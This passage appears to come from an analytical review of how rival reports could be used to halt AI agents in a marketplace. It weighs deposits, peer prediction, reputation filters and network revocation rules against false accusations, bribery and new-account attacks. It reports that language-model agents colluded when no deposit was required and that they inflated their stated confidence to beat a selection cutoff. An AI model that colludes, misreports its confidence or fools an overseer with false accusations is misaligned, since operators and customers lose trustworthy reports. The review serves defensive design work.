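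Liu and colleagues argue that false accusation loses money under these rules. Let p be the chance that the manager wrongly accepts a false report, r the reward and D the deposit. The accuser's expected gain is

pr − (1 − p)D.

They reason that p is very small, because honest agents won't behave as a false report predicts, and that a large enough deposit then makes the gain negative. But the size of the deposit makes no difference to the sign. The reward consists of the deposits of the accused, so an accuser who names m agents stands to win mD, and the expected gain becomes

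D × [p(m + 1) − 1].

Raising D increases the possible winnings and the possible loss in the same proportion. Lying loses money only if p is below 1/(m + 1), which is 50% for a report that names one agent, 20% for four and 10% for nine.

The argument therefore depends entirely on p, which Liu and colleagues assume is small but do not measure. They simulated false reports in a system of ten agents with deposits of 1,000. One colluder reported truthfully, two agents reported falsely, and the manager upheld only the true report. The false reporters ended up with about 6,000 each, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, a difference equal to the lost deposit. This shows what a false reporter loses when the manager rejects every false report, but a real manager may uphold some.

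There are reasons to expect a higher p in practice. Liu and colleagues note that collusion is easy to confuse with ordinary errors, since a robot arm may miss a block because it misjudged the position. An accuser can also choose a prediction that honest agents are likely to fulfil. If A reports that B and C have agreed to keep their headphone prices within a dollar of each other, the manager may well find the prices that close even without an agreement, because competitors selling the same headphones tend to charge similar prices.

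In a market, the accuser would also gain from the halt itself. In the earlier market of four agents, with a verifier that accepts one false report in ten and a filing cost of $1, a deposit above $5 is enough to deter A from accusing B alone. If A accuses B, C and D of forming a ring, it could win the whole market, worth an extra $450 over five days, plus their three deposits, so the deposit must exceed about $73 to deter it. If the verifier accepts one such report in four, no deposit is large enough.

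An operator that judges a report by the accused's later behaviour has to leave the accused running while it watches, so the accuser can't profit from a halt that comes before the check. But real violations also continue in the meantime, and a truthful accuser loses its deposit if the colluders hear of the report and drop their plan. Liu and colleagues answer that colluders will have taken deposits from each other, which would compensate the accuser, but not all colluders will have done this.

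Language models responded to the deposits. Liu and colleagues ran the simulated agents on versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and all of them colluded when there was no honesty deposit. At the least random setting, Gemini agents no longer colluded at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek agents needed 2,000. In a trial with physical robots, several agents became eager to report others for the reward. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the scheme without anonymity, without rewards and without honesty deposits, but they did not test how the reporting deposit affects lying. They only argued that removing that deposit alone would bring a flood of false reports.

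*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes paying for reports from a bounty pool. An agent that notices suspicious behaviour, such as bidders who seem to take turns winning, flags it and collects a bounty if an overseer confirms the violation. The paper reports no experiment, and its open problems include false reports against competitors and the resources needed to check so many flags. The proposal requires no deposit, so if an agent loses nothing by sending a flag, any flag with some chance of success is worth sending.

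They also suggest "shadow" agents, which watch the others without competing for the same resource and earn money only by detecting collusion. A shadow agent would therefore gain only the bounty from B's halt. But it would still profit from any false accusation that fools the overseer, and A could pay it to make one.

Deposits have an advantage over penalties that an operator tries to collect afterwards. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent to escape its record. The operator already holds the deposit, so a new identity doesn't get the money back. Removing reporters whose reports fail, which a later section compares with other rules in simulations, doesn't protect against this kind of escape.

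### Scoring reports against other evidence

Deposits require someone to decide whether a report was true. Peer prediction avoids this by comparing reports with each other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a method in which each rater reports what it observed, and the system converts that report into a forecast of what another rater will report. The system then pays the rater according to the accuracy of the forecast.

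Suppose the operator asks X and Y to check B's headphone listings separately. An agent that finds a deceptive claim has reason to think there is a 60% chance that the other found one too. An agent that finds nothing puts that chance at 10%. If X reports deception, the system treats this as a 60% forecast that Y will do the same, and if X reports nothing, as a 10% forecast. It pays X one dollar minus the square of the forecast's error, which gives these payments to X:

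| | Y reports deception | Y reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| X reports deception | $0.84 | $0.64 |
| X reports nothing | $0.19 | $0.99 |

If Y is honest and X found no deception, X can expect 91 cents for saying so and 66 cents for a false accusation. If X did find deception, it can expect 76 cents for reporting it and 51 cents for keeping quiet. Lying lowers X's expected payment by 25 cents in either case. Honest reporting by both agents is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its report while the other stays honest. The operator does not need to find out what B did.

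Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium, because the scores reward agreement even when both reports are false. If X and Y agree to report nothing whatever they see, each earns 99 cents every time, compared with an average of 88 cents for honesty. If they agree always to accuse, each earns 84 cents. That is only 4 cents less than for honesty, so a small bribe from A to each of them would make the false accusation worthwhile. Neither would want to back out, because an agent that reports nothing while the other accuses gets 19 cents.

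A lone liar with a stake in the outcome is also a problem. In the market of four agents, A expects to gain $5, before costs, from a false report about B, so losing 25 cents in payments won't deter it. The operator would have to multiply all the payments by more than 20, and an honest rater would then earn about $17.60 per check. The operator could recover most of this by charging every rater a flat fee, which wouldn't change the incentives.

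Language models may also agree on a wrong answer without colluding. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade each other's answers. The models had nothing to gain from giving a rival a bad grade, and their grades tracked the truth fairly well. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model's average grade from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its actual accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the grades that models gave themselves. But Margalit and colleagues caution that agreement between judges measures reliability rather than correctness, because models may share training data and systematic errors. If X and Y run on the same model and both misread "fine in any weather" as a claim that headphones are waterproof, peer prediction rewards them for the mistake.

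Random audits can break this circle because the operator compares some reports with the facts. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested audited scoring with six language-model agents competing for two places. The agents reported how confident they were in their own work, so the study is more relevant to exaggeration than to fabricated accusations.

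In the main experiment, the agents handled 200 web searches. Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's initial confidence that its result was relevant, then asked for a final figure under different payment rules. When the only reward was for being selected, agents raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points more than they did with no reward. Of the agents that started below the cutoff for selection, 96% gave a final figure above it. Adding a payment for accuracy reduced the average increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

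Paying agents for accuracy fails near a cutoff because a small exaggeration reduces the payment very little but can be enough to get a rival halted. Suppose a marketplace halts agent B whenever its rival, agent A, states at least 70% confidence that B broke a rule, and A is 60% sure. Overstating by 10 points costs A an expected 1% of the maximum accuracy payment. If the halt is worth $50 to A, the maximum payment has to exceed $5,000 to keep A honest. If A is 69% sure, it has to exceed $500,000.

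The remedy is to cancel the benefit an agent gets from being selected, then reward it for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule and a more elaborate version of their own, which also penalizes an agent for the opportunities it takes from others and rewards it for results that an audit confirms. They showed the agents the expected payoff of every possible report and let them choose. With accuracy rewards alone, 75% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Cancelling the benefit of selection cut this to 2.1%, and the elaborate version cut it to 0.8%. However, the simpler rule selected exactly the same agents as honest reports would have in 92.5% of searches, compared with 85.5% for the elaborate version.

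To cancel the benefit of an accusation, the operator would charge A whatever it gains from B's halt, so the accuser again would not keep the gain. The operator would need to know that amount precisely. Zhou and colleagues ran a computer replay in which a program chose the best report for each agent. When they misstated the benefit by 5%, the simpler rule produced the honest selection only about 15% of the time, and the elaborate one 46.5%. A marketplace operator might estimate A's gain that closely from its own sales data, but it would miss what A earns elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits, as well as collusion between agents.

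Auditing only a sample of reports saves work but makes payments more variable. If the platform audits one report in ten, it has to multiply the audited payments by ten to keep the average the same. In the replay, payments were 15 times as variable as under full auditing for web searches, and 30 times as variable for a second task, diagnosing database faults. This doesn't change the incentives of an accuser that maximizes only its average payoff, but one with a small balance may be unable to pay when an audit goes against it, so sparse audits require larger deposits.

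The platform must also choose what to audit without regard to the reports. A marketplace would likewise have to investigate some agents at random, whether or not anyone had accused them. Peer reports were supposed to reduce this kind of central monitoring.

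## Unfair ratings in reputation systems

Online marketplaces such as eBay use reputation systems, which combine customers' ratings into a score for each seller and show it to later customers. A seller with a low score loses business, so its competitors have a reason to lower that score. Researchers have studied false ratings for more than 25 years, and many of the problems they found also affect halting schemes that rely on reports from rivals.

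### Turning ratings into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a seller's good and bad ratings to estimate the chance that its next transaction will go well:

score = (a + good)/(a + b + good + bad).

The constants a and b work like ratings that every seller has before its first sale, so they set the starting score, a/(a + b). Jøsang and Ismail set both to 1, so a new seller starts at 0.5, and a seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate of good service is, given the ratings so far. The curve narrows as ratings accumulate.

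Suppose the headphone marketplace lists only agents that score at least 0.70. Agent B has 18 good ratings and 2 bad ones, so it scores 19/22, or 0.86. If agent A bad-mouths it with six false complaints, B's score falls to 19/28, or 0.68, and the marketplace delists it. With ten times as many ratings in the same proportion, B would stay listed after as many as 56 false complaints. Bad-mouthing therefore harms sellers with short records most.

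A has 13 good ratings and 7 bad ones, so its score is 14/22, or 0.64, and the marketplace doesn't list it. Good ratings from five invented customers raise its score to 19/27, just above 0.70. Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case of such ballot-stuffing, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

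A false complaint does more damage when the cut-off is high. To stay at a cut-off of 0.70, a seller needs about 2.3 good ratings for each complaint. At a cut-off of 0.90, it needs nine. When a marketplace raises its cut-off to protect customers, a bad-mouthing rival therefore needs fewer false complaints to push a seller below it.

With larger starting constants, such as a = 18 and b = 2, B could absorb 11 false complaints instead of 5. But a newcomer that cheated every customer from its first day would also stay above the cut-off until the sixth complaint.

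### When only the ranking matters

Suppose the marketplace ignores the cut-off and sends every customer to A or B, whichever has the higher score. A could overtake B with 37 false accounts that praise A, or with 8 that complain about B. If each account does both, A needs 6. A then scores 0.71 and B 0.68, although B's customers were much happier than A's.

Some systems produce only a ranking. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) examines systems that give more weight to ratings from well-rated users. The scores in these systems are shares that add up to 100%, so when one seller's share rises, the others' shares must fall. Ballot-stuffing for seller A therefore hurts seller B even if nobody criticises B.

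Shares also hide how good or bad the sellers are. Simone and colleagues calculate how EigenTrust, a system of this type, would treat one user's 1,000 ratings of each of three sellers. In one case, Bob has 1 positive rating, Charlie has 9 positive, David has 900 negative, and the rest are neutral. In another, Bob has 100 positive ratings, Charlie has 900 positive, and David has 200 positive and 200 negative. EigenTrust subtracts negative ratings from positive ones, treats any total below zero as zero, and converts the totals to shares, so in both cases Bob gets 0.1, Charlie 0.9 and David 0. An operator who halted the agent with the lowest share would halt David in both cases, without knowing whether he had 900 negative ratings or a mixed record.

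### Hiding identities and filtering ratings

In a 2000 paper on immunizing online reputation systems against unfair ratings, Chrysanthos Dellarocas analysed both attacks and proposed a defence for each. To prevent bad-mouthing, the marketplace conceals traders' identities from each other, so an attacker can't pick out its rival. To counter ballot-stuffing, it sorts a seller's ratings into a higher and a lower cluster and discards the higher one. This filter doesn't remove unfairly low ratings, so protection against bad-mouthing depends on keeping identities hidden. A marketplace could remove names from listings before agents inspect them, but A might still recognise B by its prices or writing style.

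Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, tested four later filters. Two of them discard ratings:

- The majority filter, an addition to the beta system, discards raters whose own ratings are hard to reconcile with the seller's overall score. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process until no more raters drop out.
- iCLUB groups raters by similarity and keeps those who agree with the buyer's own experience. If the buyer has too little experience, it may fall back on the majority.

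The other two keep all the ratings but give some raters less weight:

- TRAVOS weights raters by how well their past ratings matched what the buyer then experienced.
- The "personalized" model compares a rater with the buyer on sellers they have both used, and with the majority when they have few sellers in common.

The simulated market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers. Half of the sellers were honest, and two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, together received about half of the trade. Each buyer made one purchase a day for 100 days, and honest buyers used a filter to choose between the two large sellers. Either 6 or 14 of the buyers were liars, who praised dishonest sellers and complained about honest ones. Some lied from the start, some built up trust with honest ratings first, and some opened a new account every day.

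Zhang and colleagues ran each combination 50 times. In their results, 1 means that honest buyers always chose the honest large seller, 0 means an even split, and −1 means that they always chose the dishonest one. (One figure slightly exceeds 1 because the number of purchases varied by chance.)

| Liars and their tactic | Majority filter | iCLUB | TRAVOS | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, lie from the start | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
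| 30%, honest at first | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 30%, new account daily | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 70%, lie from the start | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 70%, honest at first | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| 70%, new account daily | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With 30% steady liars, the majority filter sent honest buyers to the honest seller about 92% of the time. With 70%, that fell to about 1%, because the liars had become the majority and the filter discarded the honest raters.

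The majority filter also failed when only 30% of buyers lied but opened a new account every day. The filter discards a rater if the seller's overall score falls in the outermost 1% at either end of the rater's own beta curve, which makes it more likely to discard raters with narrow curves. If the overall score is 0.85, the filter discards an honest customer with 50 good experiences, because the bottom 1% of that customer's narrow curve ends at about 0.91. It keeps an account with a single false complaint, whose curve is so wide that the top 1% starts at 0.90. As honest buyers gained experience, the filter became more likely to exclude them, and by about day 45 the dishonest seller had made more sales than the honest one.

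Weighting raters works only if the weights differ enough. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which 14 liars each have a weight of 0.4 and 6 honest buyers each have a weight of 0.6. If everyone rates each seller once, an honest seller scores only 0.41 and a dishonest one scores 0.59. In general, liars prevail when their combined weight exceeds that of the honest raters. They must make up more than 60% of raters if the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and more than 90% if the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. New accounts have no record that would justify a very low weight, so liars who keep replacing their accounts need little more than a simple majority. The simulations tested only 30% and 70% liars, so they don't show the exact share at which each filter fails.

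Combining filters helped if the one that weights raters by trust came first. Zhang and colleagues used TRAVOS or the personalized model to remove every rater with a trust score below 0.5, then applied the majority filter or iCLUB to the rest. Three of the four combinations scored at least 0.87 against every attack. The fourth, TRAVOS followed by the majority filter, scored −0.57 when 70% of buyers rated honestly at first and then lied, because TRAVOS gave those buyers trust scores slightly above 0.5. Applying the majority filter first didn't work because it removed honest raters before the second filter could give them more weight.

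A halting scheme could easily face a majority of liars. In the market of four agents, A, C and D all gain from B's halt, so three of the four have a motive to accuse B falsely. The filters that worked best when 70% of raters were liars compared raters with the buyer's own purchases, which no liar can alter. An operator that buys no headphones has no such record to check reports against, but it could make test purchases, as the staff of Consumer Reports did for a rating service that Jøsang and Ismail mention. These would serve the same purpose as the random audits described earlier. They would also help the operator score reporters by their reliability, a method that a later section compares with other rules.

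### One false complaint per client

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes a way to limit false complaints by letting the provider respond to the client who makes them. In its model, a client buys repeatedly from one provider, such as a pizza delivery service. If a pizza arrives late, the provider can admit it and refund the client, and the system then takes no feedback. If the provider claims the delivery went well, the client can complain. A complaint loses the provider future business, and the client pays a small fine for making it.

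In their example, the fine for complaining is 1% of the price of a pizza, which wouldn't deter a client with an outside reason to harm the provider. But after a good delivery, an honest client has nothing to complain about and an ordinary selfish client won't pay a fine for no benefit, so the provider can conclude that anyone who complains is malicious. The provider isn't allowed to refuse that client's next order, but it can make no effort to fill the order and then refund the client, which rules out another complaint. The malicious client then has no reason to keep ordering, so it makes at most one false complaint.

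The limit is weaker if honest clients sometimes complain by mistake, because a malicious client can then pass for a careless one. The provider will keep serving a client who complains wrongly about a share ν of orders as long as

ν ≤ (αp − c)/ε̄,

where α is the chance that a properly handled order arrives on time, p is the price, c is the cost of the effort and ε̄ is what a complaint costs the provider. With Jurca and Faltings' figures of α = 0.99, p = 1, c = 0.8 and ε̄ = 2.5, the limit is 7.6% of orders. They suggest better feedback forms to reduce honest mistakes, since a provider that expects few mistakes will recognise a malicious client sooner.

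If a complaint led to a halt that cost the provider 250 times the price of a pizza, the provider could tolerate only about one mistaken complaint in 1,300 orders. It would have to stop serving almost any customer who ever complained by mistake.

Jurca and Faltings assume that clients can't easily change identity. If they can, the limit of one false complaint applies to each account rather than to each person. An attacker who opened 57 accounts, enough to push even the well-established version of B below the cut-off, would pay a total of 0.57 in fines, about half the price of one pizza. Each account would have to order a pizza first, but the attacker would receive the pizzas it paid for.

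Instead of creating new accounts, an attacker can also pay real customers to complain. In Jurca and Faltings's model, this is the only profitable form of collusion, and each paid customer can make only one false complaint. That limit protects a seller whose score depends on hundreds of ratings, but not an agent that the operator will halt after a single report.

The provider's defence also works only against its own customers. B can refund A's purchases, but it can't stop A from reading B's public listings and reporting them.

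### New accounts, abandoned accounts and retaliation

*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) classifies the attacks on current reputation systems. Besides bad-mouthing and ballot-stuffing, these include collusion between users and Sybil attacks, in which one user creates many identities. They also include whitewashing, in which a user abandons an identity with a bad record and starts again, and on-off attacks, in which a user behaves well most of the time so that occasional misconduct looks like error.

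Wu and Konstantinidis also compared five reputation systems for groups of cooperating software agents or robots, published between 2016 and 2024. Two of the five address bad-mouthing and two address Sybil attacks, but only one addresses ballot-stuffing or whitewashing. That system, from 2024, covers every attack just listed except collusion. It confirms that an agent carried out a task by having the agent prove where it was, so it doesn't have to rely on another agent's rating. A marketplace could similarly check what a shopping agent told a customer by keeping a log of the conversation.

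Users gain by whitewashing, or starting over under a new identity, when a newcomer's score is better than their own. With both constants at 1, the beta formula gives a newcomer 0.5, so any seller with a lower score gains by starting over. Simone and colleagues point out that systems recording only negative ratings are particularly vulnerable, because users can erase a bad record by changing identity. A halting scheme that counts reports against each agent is such a system, and it gives a new agent the same clean record as one that has followed the rules for years.

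Treating newcomers with suspicion makes this less attractive but exposes them to false accusations. In *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, Gaur and Sharma (2011) start new sellers with a score of zero. If a seller cheats a buyer before its score passes a threshold, that buyer never considers it again. Each buyer keeps its own list, so an honest newcomer listed by mistake loses one customer. If all buyers shared a list, one false complaint could keep the newcomer out of the market permanently.

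Wu and Konstantinidis favour linking each account to a unique real-world identifier, much as Chan and colleagues propose for AI agents. This would deal with both invented and abandoned accounts.

Retaliation also distorts ratings by suppressing true complaints. In Jurca and Faltings' model, a provider can threaten to refuse future orders from anyone who complains. In their example, a pizza restaurant's clients may put up with occasional late deliveries, and even rate them as good, because the alternative restaurant charges 20% more. With the example's figures, up to 10% of ratings could be false praise of this kind. A client can overcome the threat by complaining every time, even when complaining incurs a fine, until the provider decides that cheating this client is too expensive. The provider will deliver bad service to such a client at most three times if it initially believes that 20%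 of clients always report honestly, and at most once if it believes that 40% do.

Competing agents could retaliate more severely, since B can answer A's report with one of its own. The threat might deter A from lying, but it might also deter A from reporting a real deception.

### When a bad score leads to a halt

After six false complaints, B's score was 0.68. If B could keep trading, two more satisfied customers would bring it back to 0.70, and 38 would restore its original 0.86. If the operator halts B at 0.68, B has no more customers, so its score stays there.

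Filters also need time to correct their mistakes. When 70% of buyers lied from the start in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, TRAVOS and the personalized model made many errors before buyers had enough experience to identify the liars. Both improved as trade continued, and the honest seller ended up ahead. If a low score on one of the first days had removed that seller from the market, the improvement would have come too late.

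Some reputation systems speed up recovery by gradually discounting old ratings. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every existing rating by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a complaint has only 12% of its original weight after 20 further ratings. But a seller's good ratings lose weight in the same way. If B has a long history in which 90% of ratings were good, spread evenly over time, its score is about 0.83. Two false complaints in a row lower it to 0.69, and one good rating raises it to 0.71. Without forgetting, B could have withstood 56 complaints after only 200 ratings. In an ordinary marketplace, the quick recovery makes up for the quick fall, but if an operator halts B at 0.69, B can't earn the good ratings it needs to recover.

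Jurca and Faltings describe a rule, proposed by Dellarocas in 2005, that bans a seller with a fixed probability after each negative report. If that probability were 5%, six false complaints would give B a 26% chance of a ban, whether it had 20 good ratings or 20,000. Jurca and Faltings note that clients may hesitate to complain under this rule because they could lose a trading partner. A competitor that wants B banned would not have this reason to hesitate.

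The other makes the seller buy a licence, and each negative report destroys part of its value. Once nothing is left, the seller must pay to restore it, and can keep trading if it has enough money. B would then lose money instead of customers to false complaints, and an operator that later found them to be false could refund the money.

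## Computer networks whose members can expel one another

In some computer networks, one machine's accusation can cut another off from the rest. The designers of these networks faced much the same problem as the designer of a scheme for halting AI agents. The earliest work dates from the 1960s, when engineers worried about broken hardware rather than rivals, but its central result also applies to deliberate false accusations.

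### How many liars a group can withstand

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, considered a computer made of n units that test one another. A working unit always gives the right verdict on the unit it tests, while a faulty one may give either verdict. Preparata and colleagues proved that someone who sees only the verdicts, and knows that at most t units are faulty, can identify all the faulty ones only if n is at least 2t + 1 and each unit has at least t others testing it.

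Suppose that, of three units A, B and C, A and C each say that the other is working and B is faulty, while B says that both of them are faulty. If at most one unit is faulty, it must be B. If two may be faulty, A and C could be lying together about a working B, and the verdicts would be the same.

With five units, a group of three and a group of two can accuse each other in the same way. The group of three is right if no more than two units are faulty. If three may be faulty, the verdicts are equally consistent with an honest majority and a lying one, and further tests among the same five units can't show which it is.

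The number of testers matters because all of a unit's testers may be faulty. If up to two of the five units are faulty and only A tests B, A may be faulty, in which case its verdict would not show whether B is faulty too.

If every unit tests every other, 2t + 1 units are always enough. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that with fewer tests, meeting both conditions is enough as long as no two units test each other. An operator who can repair one unit and then test again needs even fewer tests. Preparata and colleagues give a design for 14 units, up to six of them faulty, that always finds at least one faulty unit with 24 tests, whereas finding all six at once would take at least 84. Both approaches require more than half the units to be working.

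A market of rivals can't meet that requirement. If all of B's competitors may lie about B, then t is n − 1, and n would have to be at least 2n − 1, which is impossible with two or more agents. Adding competitors doesn't help, since each new one may also lie. In the headphone market, the operator would need at least three neutral agents alongside A, B, C and D, and would have to be sure that no more than three of the seven were lying.

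The theorem covers only what an operator can infer from verdicts, so an operator who also has logs or test purchases can do better. It also assumes, optimistically, that honest testers never make mistakes.

### Sharing accusations or only praise

In a mobile ad hoc network, devices such as phones pass on each other's messages without fixed relay stations. A device can save its battery by sending its own messages and dropping those of other devices. Under two early protocols, the other devices respond by refusing to serve the offender, but the protocols differ in what information devices may share.

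*Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2002) tests a protocol in which each device listens to check that its neighbour forwards messages. If the neighbour drops too many, the device stops using it and sends others an alarm. A device acts on an alarm only if it fully trusts the sender, or if several partly trusted senders report the same thing and its trust in them adds up to full trust. Even then, it gives the alarm less weight than its own observations.

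In simulations of 50 devices, about a third of which dropped messages, an unprotected network lost around 70% of its messages to them. With CONFIDANT, the loss was always below 3%, and the network still worked almost normally when 60% of devices misbehaved. However, the misbehaving devices only dropped messages and never sent false alarms, so the simulations didn't test how well CONFIDANT withstands lies. Because CONFIDANT adds up the trust placed in accusers, each additional accuser adds weight, and three partly trusted rivals could meet the threshold together.

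*CORE* (Michiardi and Molva, 2001) lets devices share only positive reports. When a request succeeds, the reply lists the devices that helped, and each device that receives the reply raises its ratings of those listed. A device lowers another's rating only because of its own observations, and it refuses to serve any device whose overall rating is below zero. No device can slander a rival under these rules. Withholding praise can't get a rival refused service either, because a good rating fades over time to zero but no further.

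The drawback is that warnings don't spread. In an example network that Michiardi and Molva describe, three neighbours can detect a device's misbehaviour, but no warning reaches the other devices. A deceptive shopping agent could likewise keep finding customers who hadn't dealt with it before. CORE is also vulnerable to false praise. Michiardi and Molva assume that misbehaving devices can't collude, so none has a reason to praise a stranger. But a company that runs several agents has an obvious reason to have them praise each other.

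In *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003) argue that banning shared reports does more harm than allowing them and coping with the lies. In their method, a device accepts another's report only if it is roughly compatible with the information the device already has. This blocks sudden false accusations against a device with a good record, but it would also block the first true reports about an agent that began to deceive people after months of good behavior.

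### Expulsion by vote

Sensor networks consist of many small, cheap devices. They may be scattered across a battlefield, for example, where an enemy may capture and reprogram some of them. Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, proposed letting the sensors vote to expel a suspect. Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007), in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, explain how the vote works. Before deployment, the owner creates a secret number for each sensor, splits it into shares and gives them to the sensors that can communicate securely with it. A sensor votes against another by revealing its share of that sensor's secret. When enough sensors have done so, they can reconstruct the secret, and publishing it signals the others to delete the keys they use to communicate with the suspect.

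A revealed share can't be taken back, so even a few stray votes a year would eventually expel B. Chan, Perrig and Song therefore create a separate secret for each period, and a vote counts only in the period its share belongs to. A marketplace that halts an agent after three complaints also needs complaints to expire, or it will halt every agent that stays in business long enough.

Voting has other weaknesses. In *Suicide for the Common Good*, Clulow and Moore (2006) point out that sensors lose nothing by voting falsely and that captured sensors can gather in one place to form a local majority. A violator can also avoid expulsion by misbehaving in front of fewer witnesses than the number of votes required. Moore and colleagues add that mobile attackers need only enough captured sensors to cast the required votes. If expulsion takes five votes, five captured sensors can travel through the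 network and remove every honest sensor they meet.

Moore and colleagues suggest reversing the vote, so that each sensor must regularly collect enough votes from its neighbours to stay in. This saves storage and makes each sensor do the work of staying in. But it also lets neighbours expel a sensor without accusing it of anything. If B needs votes from six of its ten neighbours, any five can expel it by not voting. In a market where all the voters are rivals, B might get no votes.

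### Expelling the accuser with the accused

Clulow and Moore propose a way to expel machines without a vote. A machine that sees another misbehave broadcasts a signed message naming both of them, and the rest of the network cuts off both. The accusation is credible because the accuser must leave too. One honest witness is enough to remove a violator, and an attacker with ten captured machines can remove at most ten honest ones.

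This stops an ordinary selfish liar. In the headphone market, four agents share $120 a day equally, so A would lose $150 over five days by removing B and gain nothing, even if the operator believed every accusation.

It also stops most companies that own several agents. Suppose a company owns m of the n agents that split a market equally. Sacrificing one to remove a rival changes the company's share from m/n to (m − 1)/(n − 2), which is an increase only if it already owns more than half of the agents. With two out of four it breaks even, and with two out of five its share falls from 40% to 33%.

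The calculation changes if the accuser is expendable. Suppose A can open a new account for $5 and use it to accuse B before the account has any customers. A loses $5 and gains $50 over five days. Three such accounts would remove B, C and D, and A would gain $450 for $15. Moore and colleagues warn that even an unsophisticated attacker can do the same with sensors, using low-value machines to remove high-value ones. An agent that its owner is about to retire is also expendable, however much it used to earn.

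Clulow and Moore say that machines must be of similar value, or that removing a valuable one should require several accusers. A marketplace could accept accusations only from agents with as much business as the accused, or require a deposit of the same value. But this would exclude small agents with no stake in the outcome and leave accusations to large ones, which are more likely to be rivals.

Bribes are another problem. If A and B both leave, C and D each earn $60 a day instead of $30, so together they gain $300 over five days. They could pay A $200 to accuse B, and all three would profit.

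The rule also punishes truthful accusers as much as liars. Clulow and Moore require honest machines to put the good of the network above their own. Moore and colleagues consider this reasonable when one owner deploys all the machines, as an army does with its sensors. But the flight-booking agent E would have to give up its whole business to report B's deception. Competing agents would therefore file few false reports under this rule, but also hardly any true ones.

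A captured machine can also misbehave openly so that many honest machines sacrifice themselves to remove it, which Moore and colleagues call a flypaper attack. The remedy is to accept only the earliest accusation and let the other accusers stay. In their simulation of a network of 1,000 machines, two simultaneous accusations raised the workload by about half compared with one, and most further accusations added less. However, an attacker who can split the network into parts that can't communicate can still cause the loss of one honest machine in each part.

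### Voting or sacrifice

*Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) compares voting with joint removal in networks of cars, which are in contact for only a few seconds. An attacker might broadcast a false warning of ice so that other drivers leave the road clear. Each car that detects the lie can do nothing, vote to expel the attacker, or give up its own current identity to remove the attacker at once. The model assigns a cost of 1 to giving up an identity and a smaller cost, v, to voting.

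If the attacker does a fixed amount of damage, the cars suffer the same harm whether it is expelled early or late, so each car leaves expelling it to those that act later. When Raya and colleagues tried to simulate this version, no car expelled any other, because the cars that were supposed to act last had driven out of range.

If the damage grows by δ with every step of delay, cars act sooner. With r votes still needed and enough cars left to cast them, a car votes if

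v + (r − 1)δ < 1.

The left side is a member's loss from voting plus the damage done while the other votes come in, and the right side is its loss from ending the attack immediately. Raya and colleagues set v at 0.02 and δ at 0.1, so voting leads to the smaller loss when ten or fewer votes are needed.

Raya and colleagues also worked out how many votes to require. A higher number, n, lets attackers do damage for longer but makes false expulsions harder. They assume that M attackers can expel at most M/n honest cars, and they minimise n + M/n, which gives n = √M. With nine attackers, the best number is three. In setting the limit at M/n, they in effect assume that attackers use up their votes. The limit does not apply to the travelling attackers that Moore and colleagues describe, who can vote repeatedly.

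Raya and colleagues simulated 303 cars driving through Manhattan. Between 5% and 30% of the cars were attackers, which tried to expel as many honest cars as they could. The simulation compared joint removal, a fixed requirement of five votes, and the researchers' own protocol, which adjusts to conditions. Joint removal and the adaptive protocol were both good at removing attackers, but the network lost many more honest cars under joint removal. The five-vote rule protected honest cars well when there were few attackers. As attackers became more common, it was slow to remove them, and more honest cars were shunned by others.

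The adaptive protocol usually required only one vote. That suits a network where an attack does more damage every second and expulsion is temporary until a central authority decides whether to make it permanent. More caution is needed when a halted agent would lose its customers. Raya and colleagues also left for future work the case of an attacker that plans its accusations strategically, as a competing agent would.

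In their simulations, Raya and colleagues had cars check every message. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, the cars expelled many honest cars, so the researchers lowered the rate to 0.01%. Each car broadcast about 200 messages a minute, so an honest car would look guilty to a given neighbour about twice a minute at the 1% rate and about once every 50 minutes at 0.01%. An AI agent that screens all of a rival's messages would also produce many mistaken reports unless its false-alarm rate was similarly low.

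### Accusations that carry their own proof

None of these rules is necessary if the accuser can prove the charge. Clulow and Moore distinguish evidence that convinces everyone from evidence that convinces only the machine that holds it. A digital signature convinces everyone, because only the signer could have made it and anyone can check it. Many cheap devices authenticate messages with a key that the sender and receiver share. If B sends A such a message, A can tell that it came from B, but the message proves nothing to a third machine, C, because A could have produced it itself.

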